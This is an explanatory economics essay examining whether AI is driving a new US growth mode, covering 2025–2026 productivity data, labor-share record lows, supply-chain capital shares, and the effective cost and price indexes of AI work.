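Labor productivity in the nonfarm business sector, which produces about three quarters of US GDP, grew 2.1% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it grew at an annualized rate of 3.6%, with output up 3.7% and hours worked up only 0.1% (Times of Oman, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

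| Quarter | Change from previous quarter, annualized | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | −0.9% | 2.0% |
| 2025, second | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 2025, third | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| 2025, fourth | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 2026, first | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| 2026, second | 2.1% | 2.2% (before revision) |
| 2026, third | 3.6% | 2.1% |

The two columns show opposite trends in 2026. Annualized quarterly growth rose from 0.8% to 2.1% to 3.6%, while year-over-year growth fell from 2.9% to 2.1%, mainly because the very strong middle of 2025 dropped out of the comparison. The year-over-year figure is more trustworthy because annualizing multiplies a quarter's change by about four, so an error of half a percent in one quarter's hours moves the annualized rate by two points.

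Revisions are often as large as the changes people are looking for. The bureau first put growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8%. By June it had cut the figure to 0.3% (Quartz, 2026), and by September it had raised it back to 0.8%. It also raised its second-quarter estimate from 1.4% to 2.1%. Earlier in the year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 without changing its output estimates, which raised productivity growth for both years.

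TFP growth fell from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). In the same release, labor productivity grew by 2.2% in 2025, of which extra capital per hour contributed 0.9 points and a more skilled workforce 0.4. TFP growth averaged 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.6% from 2007 to 2019 and 1.3% from 2000 to 2007. These figures are some evidence that growth is not already accelerating, though the 2025 TFP figure is preliminary and the J-curve could be holding it down.

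Labor productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, well below the 3.5% ceiling. That is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but roughly equal to the average since 1947. These figures don't rule out an acceleration that has only just begun. If productivity growth had started doubling every five years from 1.5% at the end of 2022, it would have been about 2.5% in the third quarter of 2026, close to the 2.1% that the bureau measured over the year. On that path, it would reach 3% by the end of 2027 and pass 4% in 2030, a rate that an ordinary boom would be unlikely to match.

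### What has raised output per hour

Economists disagree about whether AI has contributed to the recent improvement. Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, argued in February 2026 that the US was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase". The government had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters expected GDP growth of 3.7% for the fourth quarter. He reasoned that productivity must have surged for output to grow that fast with so few new workers, and he estimated that it grew 2.7% in 2025. He also said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

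The official figures were lower, with nonfarm business output growing at an annualized rate of only 1.3% in that fourth quarter and productivity growing 2.1% for the year. Brynjolfsson had compared productivity growth with an average of 1.4% over the past decade, so the official figure removes nearly half of the jump he wanted to explain, though it doesn't refute his interpretation. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics argued more narrowly for an AI effect, noting that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search site, also saw an emerging structural shift in the gap between output and hours, but listed AI as only one of several possible causes.

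CSIS attributes the improvement to the release of hoarded labor. On this account, many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did. When they later let staff go, or didn't replace those who left, output per hour rose without any new technology. Ordinary TFP figures can also rise this way, since they count an idle worker's hours as labor input.

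Luck's first evidence is output growth. Between 1995 and 2000 it rose to about 5% a year, from its usual 3%, and productivity growth rose with it. Since 2022, output has grown at about its earlier pace while labor input has grown more slowly, as also happened after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. He also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of total factor productivity that removes the effect of working people and machines harder, which grew by just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

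The comparison between industries provides stronger evidence. Luck used six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with the chatbot Claude. None of them predicted which industries had slower growth in hours worked after 2022, or which had faster productivity growth through 2024. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept in 2021 predicted the slowdown in hours, even when he included the AI measures in the same regression. But detailed industry productivity data end in 2024, so the test can't detect an effect that began in 2025 or 2026.

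A rough calculation supports the hoarding account up to the end of 2025. Labor productivity fell by 1.6% in 2022, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), about three points below the usual growth of 1.3%. Growth has since averaged 2.4% by Luck's figures, which over three years adds up to about three points more than usual. This excess roughly matches the earlier shortfall, as one would expect if firms were returning to normal staffing.

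But firms can release surplus workers only once. If that process was largely complete by the end of 2025, productivity growth should have dropped back in 2026, yet it was still 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. Luck also describes hours as falling, but by the bureau's count they rose 0.4% in 2025 and have continued to rise slowly. Hoarding probably explains much of the rebound from 2022 and less of the growth since.

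Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains largely predate AI. He credits a decade of conventional automation, restraint in hiring after the pandemic, and capital spending, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*. The timing of the gains supports his view. Labor productivity grew by an average of 2.2% a year from 2019 to 2025, but by only 1.6% a year after 2020, so most of the improvement on the previous business cycle came in 2020, before generative AI was in wide use. Part of that year's jump occurred because many less-skilled workers lost their jobs in the pandemic and dropped out of the average.

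Capital spending is a less convincing part of Daco's explanation. Capital per hour grew by 2.2% a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 1.8% in the previous cycle. The bureau's figures imply a capital share of about 0.4, so the faster growth in capital accounts for less than 0.2 points of the 0.7-point improvement in labor productivity growth. More of the improvement appears in TFP, where it could reflect automation, better management, errors in measuring hours, or AI.

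These disagreements are about whether there is a technology boom at all. Even if Brynjolfsson is right about a harvest phase, we would expect one in the middle of an ordinary boom, so his reading gives almost no reason to favor a new growth mode as the explanation.

### Forecasts of the size of the boom

In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) adjusted its baseline forecast for AI's effect on productivity for the first time, according to CSIS. The CBO estimates in a sensitivity analysis that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would reduce federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. Luck estimates about $2.2 trillion in extra borrowing if forecasters treat the recent productivity gains as lasting and the part due to slower growth in hours worked then reverses completely. The CBO's adjustment is a forecast, so it isn't additional evidence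 that AI has already raised productivity.

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) has one of the lowest estimates of the gains. He uses a standard result in economics, Hulten's theorem, which says that for small improvements

$$\text{gain in TFP} = \text{share of the economy affected} \times \text{average cost saving}$$

He calculates that about 20% of work tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy, are exposed to AI, and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. He takes a 27% saving on labor costs from early experiments with chatbots, which comes to about 14% of total costs once he allows for other inputs. Multiplying the two gives a TFP gain of about 0.66% over the decade. With the extra investment this would encourage, output rises by around 1%, which is the source of the 0.12% a year mentioned earlier.

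The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on inputs that describe the AI of 2022 and 2023. The experiments measured how much faster people wrote or answered customers with a chatbot's help. By early 2026, Brynjolfsson had found a small group of users whose AI agents completed whole workflows in hours instead of weeks. If half of all tasks were exposed, firms automated 80% of those, and automation cut the total cost of the automated tasks by 40%, the same formula would give a gain of 16%, close to the 20% boom in the worked example. The theorem is less reliable for changes that large, because tasks that AI can't do would start to limit output.

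Acemoglu also leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of research. His formula counts each cost saving once, so it yields a one-time gain in the level of output whatever the inputs. A low estimate from it is a reason to expect a small boom over the next decade, but it isn't evidence about the likelihood of a new growth mode, which the formula excludes by assumption.

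## The labor share of income

If machines replaced workers throughout the economy, labor's share of income should eventually collapse, which an ordinary technology boom would not cause. The U.S. share fell to its lowest level on record in 2026. But the share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and a real acceleration can be well underway before it changes.

### How the share responds to more capital

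Let $k$ be effective capital per worker, meaning the amount of equipment, software and buildings per worker multiplied by how much work each unit does. When $k$ rises, each unit of capital becomes less scarce and earns less relative to a worker's wage. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, determines how much less: a 1% rise in $k$ lowers the return on a unit of capital, relative to the wage, by $1/\sigma$ percent. Capital's income relative to labor's therefore changes by $1 - 1/\sigma$ percent. For changes of any size,

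$$\frac{s_K}{s_L} = c\,k^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

where $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the capital and labor shares and $c$ is a constant.

Suppose labor starts with 60% of income, so capital earns 0.67 times as much as labor, and $k$ then rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, so the ratio of capital income to labor income rises by a factor of 1.58, to 1.06, and labor's share falls to 49%. With an elasticity of 0.8, the exponent is −0.25, so the ratio falls to 0.37 and labor's share rises to 73%. The table gives results for other elasticities, along with output and wages relative to their starting levels.

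| Elasticity | Labor share after a tenfold rise in $k$ | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.8 | 73% | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 1.25 | 49% | 2.9 times | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 32% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| Perfect substitutes | 13% | 4.6 times | unchanged |

Labor's share of income moves slowly unless capital is a very close substitute for labor. At an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, effective capital per worker would have to rise almost 8,000-fold to lower labor's share from 60% to 20%.

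Most estimates of the elasticity are below one. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a review with an average of 0.3 and two recent studies with values between 0.4 and 0.7. At such values, adding more machines of existing kinds raises labor's share. Computers roughly fit this pattern, as their share of private business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously.

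The formula holds only while the set of tasks that machines can do stays the same. When machines take over a task from people, $c$ rises, and labor's share can fall even if the elasticity is well below one. AI is more likely to lower the share this way than by increasing the quantity of capital.

### Wages can rise while the share falls

The average wage is the labor share multiplied by output per worker, so it rises whenever output per worker grows faster than the share shrinks. With an elasticity of 1.25, a tenfold increase in capital cuts labor's share by about a fifth but still more than doubles the wage. As in Nordhaus's model, more capital raises wages unless machines are perfect substitutes for workers.

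Wages can also fall outright. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with two sectors, one run entirely by robots and one in which people work with equipment. As robots improve, investors move capital into them and out of the equipment, which leaves workers with less to work with. Wages then rise only if technology in the workers' sector improves fast enough to compensate. If equipment earns a third of that sector's income, worker productivity has to grow at least half as fast as robot productivity to keep wages from falling. For example, if robots improved by 10% a year, wages would fall unless technology made workers at least 5% more productive each year.

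In the very long run, the cost of computing may determine wages. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers a world where computing power can do all economically valuable work. Wages there converge to the value of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work. Suppose it would take one unit of computing to reproduce everyone's work and the economy has nine units. Labor would then earn a tenth of income. With 99 units, it would earn a hundredth, though each worker's pay need not have fallen.

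Rising wages are therefore no evidence against a new growth mode, and a falling labor share doesn't mean workers are getting poorer. Real hourly compensation in US nonfarm business rose 1.0% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, when the labor share was at a record low.

### Why a new growth mode might not lower the share at first

Tasks that only people can do may keep labor's share high for a long time, as in the model of Aghion and colleagues. Suppose that 40% of spending goes to automated tasks, that better machines cut the price of those tasks by 90%, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The automated tasks' share of spending then falls to 17%, and the other 83% goes to tasks people do. Labor's share would stay at 60% only if machines kept taking over new tasks.

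Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines kept improving, capital's share of US private business income would have fallen to almost zero by 2023. It was actually 42%. On their account, the labor share held steady in the postwar decades because rapid automation roughly offset the effect of rapidly improving machines.

Jones and Tonetti simulate the future under three assumptions about how far automation goes. In the first, machines eventually take over every task, so capital's share rises to 100% and growth explodes. In the second, people keep 3% of tasks forever. Labor's share then rises toward 100%, and growth falls toward 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at their work. In the third, their baseline, the share of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it. Growth accelerates while capital's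 share of income stays at about 36%.

If machines keep improving at their historical pace, the growth paths in all three cases are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. In the baseline version of this faster simulation, the capital share is also stable in the long run, so an economy could in principle approach explosive growth while workers still earn more than 60% of income.

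The real labor share may not behave this way, because the stable share follows from the mathematical form that Jones and Tonetti chose for the difficulty of the remaining tasks. They also measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in each decade. If the true rate was half what they measured, the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve shrinks from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

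Restrepo's model has a different long-run result because it separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. As computing expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but labor's share of income still goes to zero. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sports and religious services as work people might keep because customers want a human to do it.

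In both models, the labor share can lag behind growth. While people still do essential work, a steady share is therefore weak evidence against a new growth mode. A rising share alongside slowing growth would be more informative, since it would suggest that AI had reached tasks it couldn't take over.

### Why the share fell before generative AI

The US labor share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Barr listed three of the explanations economists have proposed: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and weaker bargaining power.

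*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) found that the labor share had fallen about five percentage points worldwide since the early 1980s. It attributed roughly half of the fall to cheaper investment goods, which encouraged firms to replace workers with machines. This explanation requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above one, and the paper estimated 1.25, the value in Nordhaus's simulation. If the estimates below one are right, cheaper capital would have raised the labor share.

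Market power can lower the labor share without any change in how firms produce. If wages are 65% of a firm's costs, raising its markup over cost from 10% to 20% reduces wages from 59% to 54% of its income. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) emphasizes a related shift of customers to the most productive firms in an industry, which lowers the industry's labor share because those firms tend to pay out a smaller part of their income in wages. The share at a typical firm hardly fell, whereas broad automation should have lowered it at most firms.

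Globalization has a similar effect on the national total. When a company moves its most labor-intensive work abroad, the work that remains at home has a lower labor share. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, calculated that exposure to imports could account for 3.3 points of a 3.9-point fall in the payroll share over 25 years. They inferred this from differences between industries, so other changes in the same industries could explain part of the 3.3 points.

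"The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share" (2013) attributes about a third of the decline in the published labor share to the treatment of the self-employed. A shop owner's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the shop, and nobody records the split. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. If owners' incomes rise faster than wages, the bureau counts the difference as capital income, even if the owners are earning more for their work.

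Housing and depreciation can also lower the labor share. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, subtracted depreciation, the part of income that only replaces worn-out capital. In the large rich economies he studied, the long-run rise in capital's share of the remaining income came entirely from housing. AI could raise depreciation's share of output, because computer chips need replacing far sooner than buildings do. If depreciation rose from 15% to 17% of output and workers kept the same share of the remainder, labor's share of output would fall from 55% to 53.7% without owners of capital gaining relative to workers.

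These estimates overlap and cover different periods, so they can't be added up. Haver Analytics, an economic data firm, suggests instead that the fall from 2000 to 2022 may have been an early effect of machines that substitute for workers. The share of income going to computers has declined, which is some evidence against that, although software profits could appear elsewhere in the accounts. Whatever the causes, labor's share fell by about eight percentage points over two decades without growth accelerating.

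### The record lows of 2026

Two official measures reached record lows in 2026, and they differ in what they count.

| | Labor share, nonfarm business | Employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Businesses outside farming | The whole economy, including government and owner-occupied homes |
| Work of the self-employed | Included, at employees' hourly pay | Left out of compensation |
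| Record low | 52.8% in the second quarter, as first published | 49.6% in the third quarter |

According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing the country's output. Leaving out the pay of the self-employed lowers labor's share. Including owner-occupied homes also lowers it, because their estimated rental value counts as income but almost nobody earns wages from it. Including government raises it, because most of government's measured output is its employees' pay.

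The Bureau of Labor Statistics has already revised the 52.8% figure for the second quarter. In November, it put the third-quarter share at 53.0% and called that the lowest level since the series began in 1947, which implies that the second-quarter figure is now at least 53.0%. The Bureau also lowered its estimate for the first quarter of 2026, from the 54.1% that Indeed Hiring Lab noted in the first release to 53.6% by the autumn. That half-point revision is larger than the share's usual fall in a year.

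*A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the U.S. labor share at 63.9% in early 2000, when its long decline began. A chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows it mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. If the share was near the middle of that range in 2022, it fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year from 2001 to 2022 and has fallen by about 0.6 points a year since. The second rate is uncertain, because a 2022 share half a point higher or lower would change it by about 0.1 points a year.

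The most recent fall was much faster. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) gives 55.3% for the start of 2025, so the share fell 2.5 points in 15 months on unrevised figures. Part of the fall reflects a high starting point, since labor costs had jumped in that first quarter. Even so, capital accumulation can't explain it, because at an elasticity of 1.25, effective capital per worker would have had to rise by about 65% in those 15 months.

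The bureau's September figures for the business sector show where the fall in the labor share came from. The share rises with hourly pay and falls with output per hour and the prices businesses charge.

| Year to | Hourly pay | Output per hour | Prices of business output | Implied change in labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 4.3% | 2.1% | 2.0% | about +0.1 points |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 3.5% | 2.1% | 4.7% | about −1.7 points |

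Output per hour grew at the same rate in both years. The labor share fell in the second year because prices rose much faster and pay rose more slowly. If AI had been replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour would probably have grown faster. The November revision raised pay growth for the second quarter of 2026, so the true fall is probably somewhat smaller.

Higher prices went largely into profits. Profit per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 17.8% over the year to the second quarter, the fastest rise since late 2021, before generative AI was widely used. JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, quoted by Phillips, finds that the return on capital moved to a higher level around the pandemic, also before the AI boom. Companies selling AI chips and cloud computing may account for some of the recent profits, but a surge in demand would also raise profits in an ordinary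 investment boom.

Taxes might explain another part. The bureau's measure of output includes taxes on production and imports, which go to neither workers nor owners. These taxes include tariffs, which the United States raised in 2025. Haver Analytics removes the taxes and finds that labor's share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022, but that AI had not extended the decline by the first quarter of 2026. Barr, by contrast, describes the fall as particularly steep over the past year. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Haver's data end just before the second quarter's sharp drop.

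### A fall that would favor a new growth mode

How fast the labor share falls depends on how much faster output grows than total pay. If output grew by 10% a year and total pay by 4%, both adjusted for the same prices, a labor share of 53% would fall to about 50% in one year and 40% in five. At the average pace since 2001, the fall to 40% would take about 30 years. Losing two or three points a year for several years would be very unusual for a technology boom, but losing that much in a single year would not be, given how much of the 2026 decline came from prices.

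Checking how many industries show a fall in labor's share helps to distinguish automation from the growth of a few profitable companies. Suppose that technology firms pay 25% of their income to workers and all other firms pay 56%. If technology firms grow from 5% to 10% of the economy, labor's overall share falls by about 1.6 points, even though its share at each firm is unchanged. A new growth mode could also start in a small sector, so a narrow fall wouldn't rule one out. But for total output to grow many times faster, machines would eventually have to take over essential work in industries such as construction, transport and health care, and labor's share should then fall within those industries too.

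A falling labor share is most informative when output is also accelerating. Higher markups, tariffs and faster depreciation can all lower the share, but none of them would make the economy grow by 6% or 8% a year, whereas replacing workers with machines could do both. So far, a falling share has not coincided with accelerating output. Nonfarm business output grew by an ordinary 2.3% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and manufacturing productivity grew by only 0.4%.

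### Capital's share of the whole supply chain

The national labor share could stay high even after machines began building more machines without people, as in Trammell and Korinek's exception, where only consumer goods still need workers. To detect this automation, one would have to look at the industries that make the machines and at their suppliers.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab does this with the network-adjusted private capital share. For each dollar spent on a product, it is the part that ends up as income from private capital anywhere in the supply chain. In simplified form,

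$$n_i = v_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,n_j$$

where $n_i$ is the adjusted share for product $i$, $v_i$ is the capital income its maker earns per dollar of sales, and $a_{ij}$ is what the maker spends on input $j$ per dollar of sales.

Suppose a company sells a server for $100, pays $10 in wages, keeps $30 as capital income and spends $60 on components. Capital earns three quarters of the income generated at the company itself, so its factory looks highly automated. But of every dollar spent on components, 50 cents goes to wages, 30 cents to capital and 20 cents to equipment makers, who pay 60% of their revenue in wages and keep the rest as capital income. When suppliers are included, capital's share is 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 38% for components and 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.38 = 53% for the server, so almost half of the server's price still goes to wages.

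At 100%, the chain would need no paid labor, and the machines could multiply as fast as they could build copies of themselves. At 53%, adding 1% more machines throughout the chain would raise server output by only about half a percent, because the number of workers would stay the same.

In July 2026, the adjusted share for electronics was flat or slightly falling. The highest adjusted share in any sector was also flat, and below its peak from earlier in the century. These figures are stronger evidence against an acceleration already under way than the national share is for one, particularly because high profits on AI chips should have raised the electronics figure even without automation. However, the measure is limited because detailed data on what industries buy from each other arrive late, and much of the electronics supply chain is outside the United States.

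AI also needs more than electronics. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay on LessWrong, compares replacing labor today with the Industrial Revolution's shift away from land, which had limited earlier economies. It calls labor's share of the AI supply chain the most uncertain quantity in judging how close such a change is, and notes a lack of serious estimates. An estimate would have to include the wages of people who build data centers and power plants, run chip factories and mines, and design the AI systems.

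## The cost of AI work relative to human work

Firms will replace workers with AI on a large scale only where AI does the same work for less. On some estimates, the price of running AI models has been falling by more than 90% a year. That decline alone is weak evidence of a new growth mode, because running the model is often a small part of the cost of a finished piece of work, and computing got cheaper for decades without making the economy grow faster.

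### What a finished task costs

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text roughly as long as a short word. In November 2026, OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Anthropic charges the same for Claude Fable 5.2 (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026).

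Token prices are a poor guide to the cost of a task because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, cost 2.5 times as much per token as its predecessor but used a third as many tokens on coding tasks. The cost per task stayed about the same (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

The cost per task still leaves out human time. The effective cost of AI labor, meaning what it costs to have AI complete work to a human standard, is

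$$\text{effective cost} = p\,n + R + (1-w)\,H$$

Here $p$ is the price per token, $n$ is the number of tokens the task takes, $R$ is the cost of having a person check the result, $w$ is the fraction of results that pass, and $H$ is the cost of having a person do the task. The last term is the cost of having a person redo the work that fails.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) applies this formula to an OpenAI test in which experts from 44 occupations compared AI output with professionals' work. The average task took a professional 404 minutes and cost $361. Checking an AI's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86.

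| Model | Success rate | Cost of running the model | Effective cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 |

GPT-5 cost eleven times as much to run as GPT-4o, but it succeeded three times as often, so its total cost was almost a quarter lower once checking and redoing were included. A professional cost 474 times as much as running GPT-5, but only 1.18 times as much when GPT-5's cost included checking and redoing, or 1.63 times if the checker kept asking for new attempts until one passed.

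These estimates underrate the models in one respect, because an attempt passed only if the expert preferred it to the professional's work. Experts most often rated GPT-5's failures as acceptable but worse. But the formula also leaves out the damage from serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, which is a little under 2% of all tasks. If the checker missed a fifth of those, an average loss of $15,000 per missed failure would cancel the whole saving.

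OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an EconoTimes article of October 2026 on the model's test scores, so an example for 2026 needs a success rate from elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer to do practical tasks. Treat that score as a success rate, and suppose that a task takes a person four hours at $50 an hour and takes one hour to check, about the same proportion as in GDPval. Suppose also that the model rereads 3 million stored tokens at $1 per million, reads and stores 160,000 new ones at $12.50, and writes 60,000 at $50. At these September 2026 prices, running the model costs $8. The effective cost is then

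$$8 + 50 + 0.274 \times 200 = \$113$$

Replacing an hour of human work with AI costs $28, compared with a wage of $50. The model itself accounts for only $2 of the $28.

Reliability affects the cost of this kind of work far more than token prices do. A 94% cut in token prices would lower the effective cost from $113 to $105. If instead the success rate rose to 95% and checking took ten minutes, the effective cost would fall to $26, or less than $7 an hour.

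People still need to check AI output in much office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on the regular tasks of its authors' employer, the research group Epoch AI. The best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two newest models also fell short of the standard for employees. But the researchers had dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model now usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated it. So the effective cost of a task can stay close to the human wage for years, then fall steeply once people can stop checking the output.

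### Price indexes for AI output

Nobody publishes a series for effective cost across the economy. *Measuring the AI Economy*, by Korinek and McKelvey (2026), is the most ambitious attempt to measure the price and quantity of AI output. They convert projections of the electricity that US data centers use for AI into hours run by each type of chip, based on each type's power draw and the mix of chips in use. They then multiply each type's hours by the hourly rent for that type to estimate spending. Part of that spending is imputed, because companies that own their chips pay no rent.

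| Year | Spending on AI computing | Computing, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $37 billion | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | $90 billion | 3.4 million |
| 2025 | $219 billion | 10.7 million |

An estimate from global chip sales, which uses largely separate data, roughly agrees once they allow for its wider coverage.

Korinek and McKelvey's price index follows the cheapest model in each of several performance tiers on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models. At constant performance, the price per token fell by about 97% a year, or 35-fold. The price of an answer fell more slowly, by 94% or 16-fold, because answers became about 2.2 times as long each year. Spending on AI use grew 2.4-fold a year, which implies that the quantity of AI output people used grew about 39-fold a year. For training, Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate that the computing needed to reach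 a given performance falls to about a third of the previous year's amount each year.

AI GDP, a proposed measure, treats all AI computing as if it took place on an island that buys electricity and labor from the human economy and sells AI services back. In 2025, the island produced $110 billion of training, which counts as investment, and $164 billion of services. Subtracting $12 billion for electricity and $11 billion for labor leaves about $250 billion, similar to the revenues of US passenger airlines. Chips and buildings don't change the total, because they are added as investment and subtracted as imports.

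Quality-adjusted AI GDP grew by about 2,600% a year and reached $31 trillion in 2025 at 2023 prices, roughly the size of the entire US economy. That figure does not measure AI's contribution, because it values 2025 output at prices that nobody would have paid for so much of it. A companion policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), recommends that statistical agencies start publishing separate AI accounts alongside the standard ones.

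Korinek and McKelvey have little information on AI companies' profit margins, so they assume that margins are stable. If companies' markup over computing costs had fallen from 50% to 20% in a year, output would have grown about 31-fold instead of 39-fold. They also assume, from anecdotal reports, that half of all computing goes to training and research and half to use. A different split would change their estimate of the size of AI use relative to the economy. Their most serious caveat is that the index treats a benchmark score as a measure of value. If buyers get little from the higher scores, most of the 39-fold growth means little economically.

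Epoch AI used a different method and found a slightly slower fall in price. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 92% (13-fold) a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers the period since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

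The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after AI first reaches it. Roodman and Bye find that this cost drops at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. Buyers who mostly need older capabilities therefore see costs fall more slowly than average. In a comment on their article, Nils Lehr objected that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so some of the fall may be a subsidy. Korinek and McKelvey cite evidence against this, at least for running the models, on which companies seem to make a modest gross profit.

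### Why the share of spending matters

A rapid fall in price is about as likely in a technology boom as in a new growth mode. The cost of computing fell by 53% a year in Nordhaus's data without any such acceleration. The price matters to total output in proportion to how much people spend on the product:

$$\text{contribution to growth} \approx \text{share of GDP} \times \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{old price}}{\text{new price}}\right)$$

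Half of the $219 billion in 2025 is about $110 billion, or 0.36% of US GDP. A 94% fall in price lowers the price's natural logarithm by 2.8, so AI use would add 0.36% × 2.8, or about one percentage point a year. If buyers kept buying the same amount of AI, they would save only a third of a percentage point of GDP. The rest comes from the additional AI people buy as the price falls, assuming each purchase is worth at least its price at the time.

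| Annual fall in price | Points of growth at 0.36% of GDP | Points of growth at 2% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 94%, as in Korinek and McKelvey | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| 92%, as in Roodman and Bye | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| 80%, or 5-fold | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| 53%, as for computing | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 25%, which would be unusually fast in official statistics | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The contribution in the top row would be 0.6 points if AI use took 30% of all computing instead of half, and 1.4 points if it took 70%.

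Korinek and McKelvey give a higher figure of 2 points in 2024 and 4 in 2025 as an upper bound, which assumes that all the measured improvement passed into final output. Much of the difference probably comes from the index formula. The growth in AI services during 2025 would add nearly 9 points to GDP at 2024 prices, but about half a point at 2025 prices. The Fisher index, which Korinek and McKelvey use for AI GDP, takes a geometric average of two such extremes, whereas the logarithm applies the falling price in small steps.

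If a technology's share of spending stays constant and its price falls at a steady rate, it adds the same amount to growth every year. One way to understand the history of computing is that cheaper computers made this kind of steady contribution, which is already part of the familiar 2% growth rate. Growth accelerates only if the share of spending rises while the price keeps falling, or if the price falls faster and faster.

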